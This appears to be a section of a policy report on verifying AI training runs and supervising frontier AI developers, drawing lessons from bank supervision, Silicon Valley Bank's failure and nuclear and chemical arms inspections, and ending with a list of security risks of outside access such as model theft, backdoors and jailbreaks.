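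A whistleblower can report something that no official knew to ask about. The chance that someone will do so depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If 50 people know about a hidden run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. If only ten know, it falls to 18%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because colleagues have the same managers, stock options and fears. A company can also restrict information so that most people working on a run never learn that it is undeclared.

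Even a vague tip can make the technical checks much more effective. In the earlier example, a run had 10,000 segments, ten of them false, and a regulator that replayed 300 at random had a 26% chance of finding at least one false segment. If the run lasted 52 days, it had about 192 segments a day. If an employee could name the day of the cheating, the regulator could replay all of that day's segments. This would take less computing than the random check and have a far better chance of finding a false segment.

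Employees are more likely to come forward if the law protects them and they know where to go. SB 53's new protections cover only certain safety staff, and an engineer who reports a hidden run may reveal trade secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest narrow programmes in which staff report privately to an official channel instead of to the press. An employee could report that an undeclared run exists and where its records are, without handing over weights or data, and inspectors could then check. Brundage and colleagues would also reward anyone who discloses unaccounted-for computing. A reward has to be large to matter to someone with valuable company shares, and it may attract false reports, which the regulator needs enough staff to investigate.

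Whistleblowing is less dependable when a government is itself hiding a violation, because the government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. It may also become less dependable at domestic companies if AI agents take over more of the engineering, because a company would need fewer people to carry out a training run, leaving fewer who could report it.

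## What does bank supervision show about inspectors who stay inside a firm?

A regulator depends less on whistleblowers if its officials work inside the company all year. The United States supervises its largest banks this way. Officials read a bank's internal records, question its staff and grade its management, but the public rarely learns what they find. Economists have studied the results long enough to estimate how much this supervision helps.

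### How examiners watch a large bank

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks. Holding companies with more than $3 billion in assets file the same quarterly report on their loans, capital and earnings, so officials can compare them line by line. The largest also send the Fed internal risk reports, some daily.

A resident examiner is a government supervisor who works continuously at one firm. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on applying this kind of supervision to AI. Supervisors can demand almost any document, attend meetings and question staff. Finance workers may not discuss work on private email or messaging services, because supervisors must be able to read those conversations later.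 Examiners also ask open questions that aren't on any form, such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

Alongside this monitoring, the Federal Reserve conducts targeted examinations of single subjects, such as a bank's plans for raising cash in an emergency. In a horizontal examination, it compares several banks on the same subject. When examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. They also rate each company every year. Most holding companies get a score from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory), but those with $100 billion or more in assets get separate grades for capital, governance and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand). A bad rating can stop a company from buying a rival or paying dividends.

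Bank supervision is expensive. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) cites $1.84 billion as the Federal Reserve's spending on supervision in 2019. Two other federal agencies each spend about $1 billion a year.

### Why the findings stay secret

The Federal Reserve treats its ratings and findings about a bank as "confidential supervisory information", which neither it nor the bank normally publishes. A bank can therefore admit a problem to an examiner without revealing it to competitors or people who might sue. Secrecy also helps prevent runs, a danger peculiar to banks. Depositors who heard about a bad rating might all withdraw their money at once, which could destroy a bank that still had time to fix the problem.

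Because examiners' findings are usually confidential, customers and investors can't act on what the government knows, and outsiders can't judge whether the examiners are doing their job. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review of Silicon Valley Bank explains that the Fed made an exception when it released its files on the bank after the bank failed.

AI companies have no depositors who might panic and withdraw their money, so the case for keeping a regulator's ratings secret is weaker for them than for banks. The regulator would still need to keep trade secrets and unfixed security flaws confidential, but it could withhold the evidence and publish the rating, perhaps after giving the company a few months to improve.

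### What examiners add to the paperwork

Beyhaghi and colleagues analysed 25,245 examinations of 2,593 holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and, if its shares were traded, its share price. These factors explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from the examiners' private information and personal judgment.

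When examiners had visited a bank, their ratings differed from the predicted rating by an extra 0.027 of a grade, or about 12% of the average difference. This effect was concentrated among banks without traded shares, which outsiders know least about. Ratings by examiners based at least 50 miles away were 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction.

Banks reduced their assets by 5.9% after a rating one grade tougher than predicted, but that doesn't show the rating was correct, because they may have reacted to it whether or not they deserved it. The results for lenient ratings are better evidence of whether examiners judged banks correctly. Banks that got one later had more bad loans (0.1 percentage points more, against an average of 1.3%), which suggests that the examiners had missed something or let it continue.

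Visits have a small effect, so an AI regulator shouldn't expect too much from placing inspectors inside a developer. But AI developers are more like the banks without traded shares, since outsiders know little about their training runs. They also have no equivalent of the standard quarterly report, which provides much of the information bank supervisors use. A regulator would probably gain more by creating such a report than by sending in examiners without one.

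Supervisors spend more time on the riskiest banks, so it is hard to tell whether closer supervision makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addresses this by matching similar banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each district than on similar banks elsewhere, and a $20 billion bank might be the largest in one district but only the tenth largest in another. The closely watched banks had safer loans and steadier results than their matches, and they grew just as fast and earned just as much.

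Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that the benefits of close supervision are smaller in normal times and appear mainly in downturns. In an earlier summary, Hirtle and colleagues noted that shareholders of closely watched banks gave up some return in exchange for lower risk. Hirtle and colleagues worked for the New York Fed, which itself supervises banks, but their study's design is strong.

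Ratings also depend on who gives them. At some state-chartered banks, federal and state examiners take turns at intervals fixed by law, so a consistent difference between their ratings can't come from the banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this arrangement to compare them and found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, and that more banks failed in states with lenient examiners. The sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* A later version of the paper attributes the gap to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. California would face a similar temptation to be lenient, because several leading AI developers are based there.

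### When banks measure their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. International rules let many large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Suppose a bank needs €80 million of capital for €1 billion of loans. If its model rates those loans as half as risky, it needs only €40 million, so the bank benefits from a low estimate of risk.

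Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that when Germany introduced this system, banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In a working-paper version, actual default rates exceeded the banks' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 50 to 100 extra defaults per 10,000 loans. An earlier draft with the same title reports that loans made under the new system defaulted more often even though the models rated them as safer. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

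An AI developer that grades its own safety tests has much the same incentive. If its model scores just below the level at which its own policy requires expensive safeguards, the developer saves money and can release the model sooner. The developer also chooses the tests and how hard to push the model, so an examiner who reads the whole file may find nothing false.

Researchers could catch the German banks because thousands of borrowers later defaulted or repaid. There is no such record for catastrophic harm from AI, so an examiner would have to rerun some of the tests or have outsiders test the same model. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have a reason to challenge a low estimate of risk because its own money would be at stake.

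### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors, and put much of the money into securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it was selling some of these securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

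The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. Its examiners had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The examiners had noticed most of the weaknesses that mattered:

| When | What examiners saw | What they did |
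|---|---|---|
| 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations | Poor management of interest-rate risk | No formal finding until November 2022 |
| Late 2021 | Basic weaknesses in planning for a loss of deposits | Six findings, but the liquidity rating stayed satisfactory |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Three urgent findings, and a lower governance rating in August |
| November 2022 | Flawed modelling of interest-rate risk | One finding, and a planned downgrade that came too late |

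The number of findings was a poor measure of the danger. Of the 31 open findings, 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one was directly about interest-rate risk.

The examiners had several reasons for holding back. The bank was profitable, and its weaknesses hadn't yet caused losses. It had also inherited good ratings from its years as a smaller bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, the team that took over in 2021 was reluctant to lower a seven-month-old rating without more evidence. Washington staff let the team postpone that year's rating while it gathered it. Examiners also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. In 2021 they warned the bank to expect a formal agreement about its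 technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

Supervisors also lacked expertise. When Silicon Valley Bank was still classed as a regional bank, one examiner typically covered its liquidity, interest-rate risk and investments, and examiners rated its liquidity as strong. In 2021, a larger team that included specialists reviewed the bank's liquidity and found basic weaknesses in every area it examined. Consultants the bank had hired to prepare it for stricter rules had missed these problems too.

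In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The bank then grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Fed staff described a "cliff effect" when it crossed the threshold, because the new team had to learn about a company that was already huge. An AI regulator with a compute or spending threshold could have the same problem if it waits for a developer to cross it before assigning anyone.

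The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review add that the bank changed its risk assumptions to reduce the measured risk, without fully addressing the actual risk. The examiners had the access they needed to discover this. In May 2022 they could have recommended an enforcement action that limited the bank's risks while it fixed the three urgent problems, but no rule required them to act by a certain date.

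### Capture and its remedies

Examiners who work with a company for years may come to favour it. Some hope for a better-paid job there, while others adopt the outlook of the people they meet every day. Confidentiality makes both harder for outsiders to notice.

The New York Fed, which supervises several of the largest banks, has faced this criticism more than once. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its supervision. His 2009 report described deference to banks and a culture in which staff hesitated to disagree with their superiors. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs seven months earlier. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and in 2014 journalists published excerpts from her secret recordings of meetings.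 The New York Fed denied that it fired her because of her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

Peter Wills, a legal scholar who has proposed supervision for AI companies, lists remedies that bank and nuclear regulators have developed. These remedies include moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job at a firm they supervised, using more horizontal examinations, and having other organisations review their work.

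Each remedy has a drawback. A new examiner has to learn the company from scratch, and the change of team at Silicon Valley Bank delayed action. Because there are only a few AI developers, an examiner who rotates may go straight to a competitor with knowledge of the first company's methods. Working away from the company's offices reduces social pressure, but evidence from Beyhaghi and colleagues suggests that distance also reduces what examiners learn.

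Reviewers can miss the same problems as the inspectors they review. Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large and regional banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found only after the bank failed that supervision hadn't kept up with its risks.

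### The rules changed in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has since told its examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and not to pay too much attention to procedures and documents. It set this out in principles published in November 2025 under its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman. Sweet (2025) reported that banking groups praised the change and that Bowman's predecessor criticised it. Bowman also planned to cut the supervision staff by roughly 30%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025).

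*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) went further in April. Examiners may now issue a safety finding only if a weakness creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances or has already caused such harm. They can mention lesser problems in non-binding observations. They must usually accept the internal auditors' word that the bank has fixed a problem, and they need a senior official's approval for horizontal reviews of the largest banks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concludes that the principles favour the banks on balance.

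The 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank give some support to Bowman's complaint about priorities. But the 2023 review also attributed slow action to a higher standard of proof, which the new rules raise again. Relying on internal auditors would have been a mistake at Silicon Valley Bank, although the rules make an exception where examiners have found the auditors ineffective, as they had there.

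### Could examiners do this at an AI company?

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggests a law that would bar companies from activities such as training above a compute threshold unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, interview staff and observe internal meetings, and could delay a release or require changes. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should give officials this much discretion only where no other kind of regulation would work, and that frontier AI is such a case.

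Continuous supervision would be affordable because there are few companies to supervise. According to the essay on continuous supervision, three to six American developers are at the frontier, so even teams of 20 would require at most 120 examiners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes standing teams modelled on the Federal Reserve's. Unlike the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft, who would test models, these teams would examine how the company works and leave the testing to separate government teams.

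Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines a fictional AI developer where ten to twelve examiners work permanently and see internal test results and records of which staff raised concerns. Because they know the company's habits, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes only two. The company also files confidential quarterly figures on how much of its research is done by AI systems, including the share of those systems' output that a person reviews. The examiners compare these figures with their own estimates. The filing closely resembles a standard bank report and reveals neither weights nor data.

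Resident inspectors also have offices at American nuclear power plants. Much of the danger there is physical, and an inspector on site can see a leaking pipe. Little of a training run is visible from an office, so AI examiners could do most of their work remotely, as British bank supervisors tend to. The essay suggests bringing them on site when they need to study a model's internals, so that the weights never leave the company. According to the essay, they would have little need for the training algorithms and would need training data only in special cases, such as checking whether someone has tampered with it. Even so, examiners would rely on the company to select and summarise most of what they read.

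Hiring examiners may be harder than paying for their offices, because AI companies can offer experts far higher salaries than a government can. The pay gap also gives those who do become examiners a reason to please a future employer. Wills thinks that public service and real authority would attract some experts. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body that could pay market wages, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. But every member company would have a seat on its board, which would make it somewhat less independent.

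AI examiners would also lack an agreed measure of safety. A bank's capital ratio compares its capital with its risky assets, and the law sets minimum levels. Guynn and Williams can therefore define serious harm partly as a loss that leaves a bank less than "well capitalized". The essay reasonably argues that the lack of a comparable number for AI companies makes flexible judgment more valuable than fixed rules. But state and federal examiners disagreed about the same banks even though they used a common scale, so AI examiners would probably disagree more.

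A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave less room for delay. Each company would publish the test results at which it must add safeguards or stop, and the government would set minimum standards for these promises. If examiners and the company disagreed about whether the safeguards were adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, carried on while examiners built the case they needed to act.

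In the fictional example, government testers find that a model has crossed a threshold, though the company's own tests had put it just below it. The examiners send a letter, and the company has seven days to answer with a plan. The public never hears about it. Under the proposal, the government would publish an annual report combining the companies' figures on automated research, but the report wouldn't show whether the examiners at any one company had enforced the rule.

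## How do arms inspectors verify what they are not allowed to see?

Bank examiners can demand almost any document, because a bank has to obey the law of the country where it operates. But arms inspectors usually work in a country that agreed to let them in and can expel them. That country may have good reasons to limit what inspectors see, since an inspection thorough enough to prove that a base holds no banned missiles could also show an enemy how to attack it.

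Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that what they call the transparency–security trade-off is the main reason rival states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

### How much inspection a deal needs, and how much it can bear

Their model has two states. One can secretly build new weapons. The other watches it, and can either reward restraint or respond with an arms race or a war. Leaving out a discount for time, the first state has no reason to cheat if:

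[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses once the other state finds out. G is the advantage the new weapons would bring, and k is the cost of trying to build them.

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds if τ, the other state's chance of noticing, is at least one in three. If the weapons effort is twice as likely to succeed in each period (λ is 20%), the required chance rises to 88%.

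A deal also has to be safe for the inspected state. If inspections reveal too much, the other state may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. If the inspected state can safely allow inspections that would catch cheating half the time, a deal is possible in the first case, but not when the weapons effort is twice as likely to succeed.

Without this danger, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because a state could open one building after another until any cheating was certain to be detected. The difficulty is therefore what else the inspectors would see. It is worst when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to a civilian one, and when it takes place near other secrets.

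In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies or newspapers would report it. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover that its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Satellites later made missile silos as easy to watch as shipyards, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the SALT I limits.

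Mobile missiles were harder to watch from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories either. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor at the exit checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules, and accepted the risk.

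Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks oppose treaties largely because the inspections are too weak, and that the trade-off keeps them weak. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, since a government may have several reasons for rejecting a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks why adversaries choose to negotiate at all.

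### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors then measure the material and compare it with the country's accounts:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

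The agency judges any gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could possibly make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing first, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns that people often mistake these figures for the minimum needed to make a bomb.

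Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should have 600 left, but inspectors find 590. The missing 10 kilograms exceed a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms. But if the plant can measure its yearly throughput only to within 1%, the error is about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the gap may be only measurement error. Accounting for compute in a large cluster has the same weakness.

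Inspectors try to make sure nobody moves nuclear material between visits. They measure a container's contents once, then close it with a wire and a uniquely marked seal, so that on the next visit they can check the seal instead of the contents. Cameras in tamper-evident boxes record activity at doors and storage pools.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with small cloths, which laboratories check for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. In 2003 these samples revealed highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared any enrichment to that level. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment. A swipe sample can show that a material was present, but inspectors need other evidence to work out how it got there.

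### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the facilities they checked covered little more than a quarter of the site. According to an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, guards escorted the inspectors to only two or three facilities, and earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid what lay behind them.

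After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons material and equipment and admit inspectors. The first team found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. At another site, Tarmiya, it noticed a power supply much too large for a factory that supposedly made transformers. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the team's photographs, and new intelligence pointed to calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to enrich uranium.

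The second team arrived unannounced at a military camp to look for the magnets. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The uranium was about 40 times the 10 tonnes that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

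Some of the secret work had taken place at the site the inspectors were visiting. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that Iraq declared 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% at Tuwaitha, and 685 grams enriched to 3% at Tarmiya. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. Measuring the declared material more accurately would not have exposed the programme, because it relied on material that was never in the accounts.

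In 1993 the agency began a reform to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it also declare uranium mines, related research and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there, and can take swipe samples.

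According to its safeguards glossary, the IAEA now looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared activity anywhere else in the country. The questions in Baker and colleagues' framework for AI are almost the same, with computing in place of uranium.

Iraq also shows how inspectors can misread a refusal. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to its Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war.

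Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a cheater could avoid detection by refusing inspection. But an AI company that refuses may be hiding an unreleased product, so the presumption is fair only if the company first had a way to answer the inspectors' questions without revealing that product.

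### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected country can't refuse, though a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection. The country may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country.

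Under managed access, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals on the convention's lists, so the inspectors don't learn a company's recipe. It can also ask them to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. But if it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means.

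Suppose inspectors suspect that a covered tank is for making nerve agent. The host might refuse to uncover it because its design is a trade secret, but let them test residue from the drain and read the delivery records. The inspectors can then report what they saw, what the host withheld and whether the tests and records were enough to settle their question.

The procedure has had little practical testing, as no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The host can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Traces of chemicals may survive four and a half days of cleaning, but a developer could delete a checkpoint in seconds. An AI version would need to freeze the records as soon as inspectors announced themselves.

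### Counting warheads under covers

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The two countries exchanged detailed inventories twice a year, gave each missile a unique identifier and notified each other when missiles moved. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

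At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host opened the missile's front section and showed them the warheads under covers, so they could count the covered objects without seeing their shape. If the host said that an object wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, which was inaccurate but easy to verify.

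Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that such checks are possible because deployed warheads are associated with silos, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. The treaty did not limit short-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage.

Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension and expired on 5 February 2026. Each country can still count the other's silos by satellite, but not the warheads on a missile.

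### Is there a real warhead in the box?

Under a treaty that covered stored warheads, inspectors would need a way to check that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Radiation measurements could do this, but they would also reveal the design. One answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, analyses it and shows only a green or red light.

Both sides have to trust this device. The host must be sure that it doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspectors must be sure that the host, who probably stores the device between visits, hasn't rigged the light. The two sides also have to decide what the device should check. If it checks only for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. Glaser and colleagues prefer to compare each item with a reference warhead, which is harder to fool but involves even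 more sensitive data.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) proposes a way to inspect a warhead without recording secret information about it. Neutrons pass through the object into detectors filled with tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when hit. The detectors contain no electronics to hack. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up for those the real warhead will block.

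Suppose both sides agree that every detector should end at 100,000 counts. At one position, a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 70,000, so the host preloads 30,000. At a position behind thicker metal, the warhead might add only 40,000, so the host preloads 60,000. Every detector ends at about 100,000, so the inspectors can't learn anything about the design from the counts.

A fake that adds 65,000 at the first position gives a reading of 95,000. Random variation in such a count is about its square root, or 316, so the fake is about 16 times that far from the agreed total. The host could preload 35,000 to hide the difference, but it has to supply detectors in pairs, and the inspectors choose which of each pair to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under test:

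| Preload | Object | Counts added | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Real warhead | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | Fake | 65,000 | 95,000 |
| 35,000 | Fake | 65,000 | 100,000 |
| 35,000 | Real warhead | 70,000 | 105,000 |

A host that prepares one detector for the fake warhead and one for the real warhead has a 50% chance that the inspectors match each detector with the warhead it was prepared for. With ten pairs of detectors, the chance that the cheating goes undetected is 1 in 1,024.

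The preload has to vary randomly too. If it were exactly 30,000 every time, only the 70,000 counts from the warhead would vary, and the readings would typically vary by 265 counts instead of 316. After many measurements, inspectors could work out the secret number from that variation.

Real detectors count far fewer neutrons. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated detectors with a total of 1,000 counts, where random variation is about 3%. They replaced the tungsten rings in a harmless test object with lead ones of the same size. With 60 to 65 detectors, their best test missed this fake less than 1% of the time but wrongly flagged 5% of genuine items, which inspectors would have to test again.

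In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors. The matching pattern passed, and three altered patterns stood out clearly. A fourth altered pattern, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, gave a weaker result, one at least as unusual as a genuine item would produce about 1.3% of the time. The experiment supports the principle, but the researchers used no nuclear material and measured the objects from only one direction.

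In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, note that the method shows only that objects match, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they already trust. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, which describes a related method, proposes getting one by picking a weapon at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base, on the reasoning that a country wouldn't put fakes on its working missiles.

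Mistakes can also reveal secret information about the warhead. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the picture. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspectors see the whole preload and could work out the design from it. Each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors can't repeat it as freely as a computer repeats a cryptographic challenge. Marleau and colleagues still think letting inspectors choose at the last minute is valuable, and it would work with other kinds of detector.

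### Where the comparison with AI holds

Chips are the part of AI development most like missiles or uranium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because they are physical, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. New technology would mainly reduce how much access the inspectors need.

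Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. They resemble the aircraft factories of the 1930s more than battleships, because the same chips can serve customers or train a banned model. Training a model also takes less time than building a battleship. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example finished its training run in 52 days, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a violation can succeed, the higher the chance of detecting it must be.

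Scher and Thiergart suggest making permitted use physically different. Inspectors could require groups of, say, 128 chips to have fast connections within the group but slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the constant exchange of updates that large training runs need, so inspectors could check cables instead of code. The idea resembles the sensor at the missile factory. This approach would suit only clusters reserved for serving users, and it wouldn't stop a developer from using them to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

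Nuclear accounting has no good equivalent for weights. Taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, but copying the K2 flagship's 758 gigabytes of weights leaves the original in place and takes less than 13 minutes at a gigabyte per second. Chips also don't keep traces of old work as a centrifuge hall keeps uranium particles, which is why Shavit's scheme has them save hashes during training. Compute thresholds are also less stable than the agency's significant quantities, which it has used for decades, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of FLOP.

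Comparing an item with a trusted reference is easier for AI in some ways, because a failed hash comparison, unlike a failed warhead test, reveals no secrets. But a reference soon goes out of date, because a developer may change its code every day, while a warhead design can stay the same for decades. A regulator also has to know that the reference is genuine. To get a genuine one, the regulator could pick a server at random while it is answering customers and hash the weights on it, much like the surprise visit to the missile base.

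The severity of the trade-off would depend partly on who runs the data centres. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites with few other secrets. Companies own most large AI data centres, but these sites hold valuable weights and may also be used for military work. The UN board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. If armed forces come to rely on the same data centres, governments will probably find inspections harder to accept, which is a reason to agree on basic counting rules early.

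A third party could inspect on behalf of both sides, as the IAEA does, though the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one. The UN board suggests that rival states build and guard data centres together for the most sensitive checks. It also reports that the most optimistic experts think verification for use between states could be built into chips in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

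Managed access may be the easiest of these methods for a domestic regulator to copy, since it needs a legal rule more than new equipment. California's SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets. Under a rule like the one for chemical plants, a developer that withheld a training log would have to answer the regulator's question another way, for example by allowing a replay of part of the run.

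## What does deeper access cost, and what limits it?

Even under managed access, an outsider learns things that only the company's staff knew before. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to rate how dangerous this is for each kind of access. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. It sorts the security risks into seven categories:

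- model theft, when someone gets a working copy by taking the weights or by distillation;
- capability reconstruction, when someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, when someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor;
- jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety controls without altering it;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
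- credential compromise, when someone steals an evaluator's login;
- access persistence, when an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends and someone exploits it.

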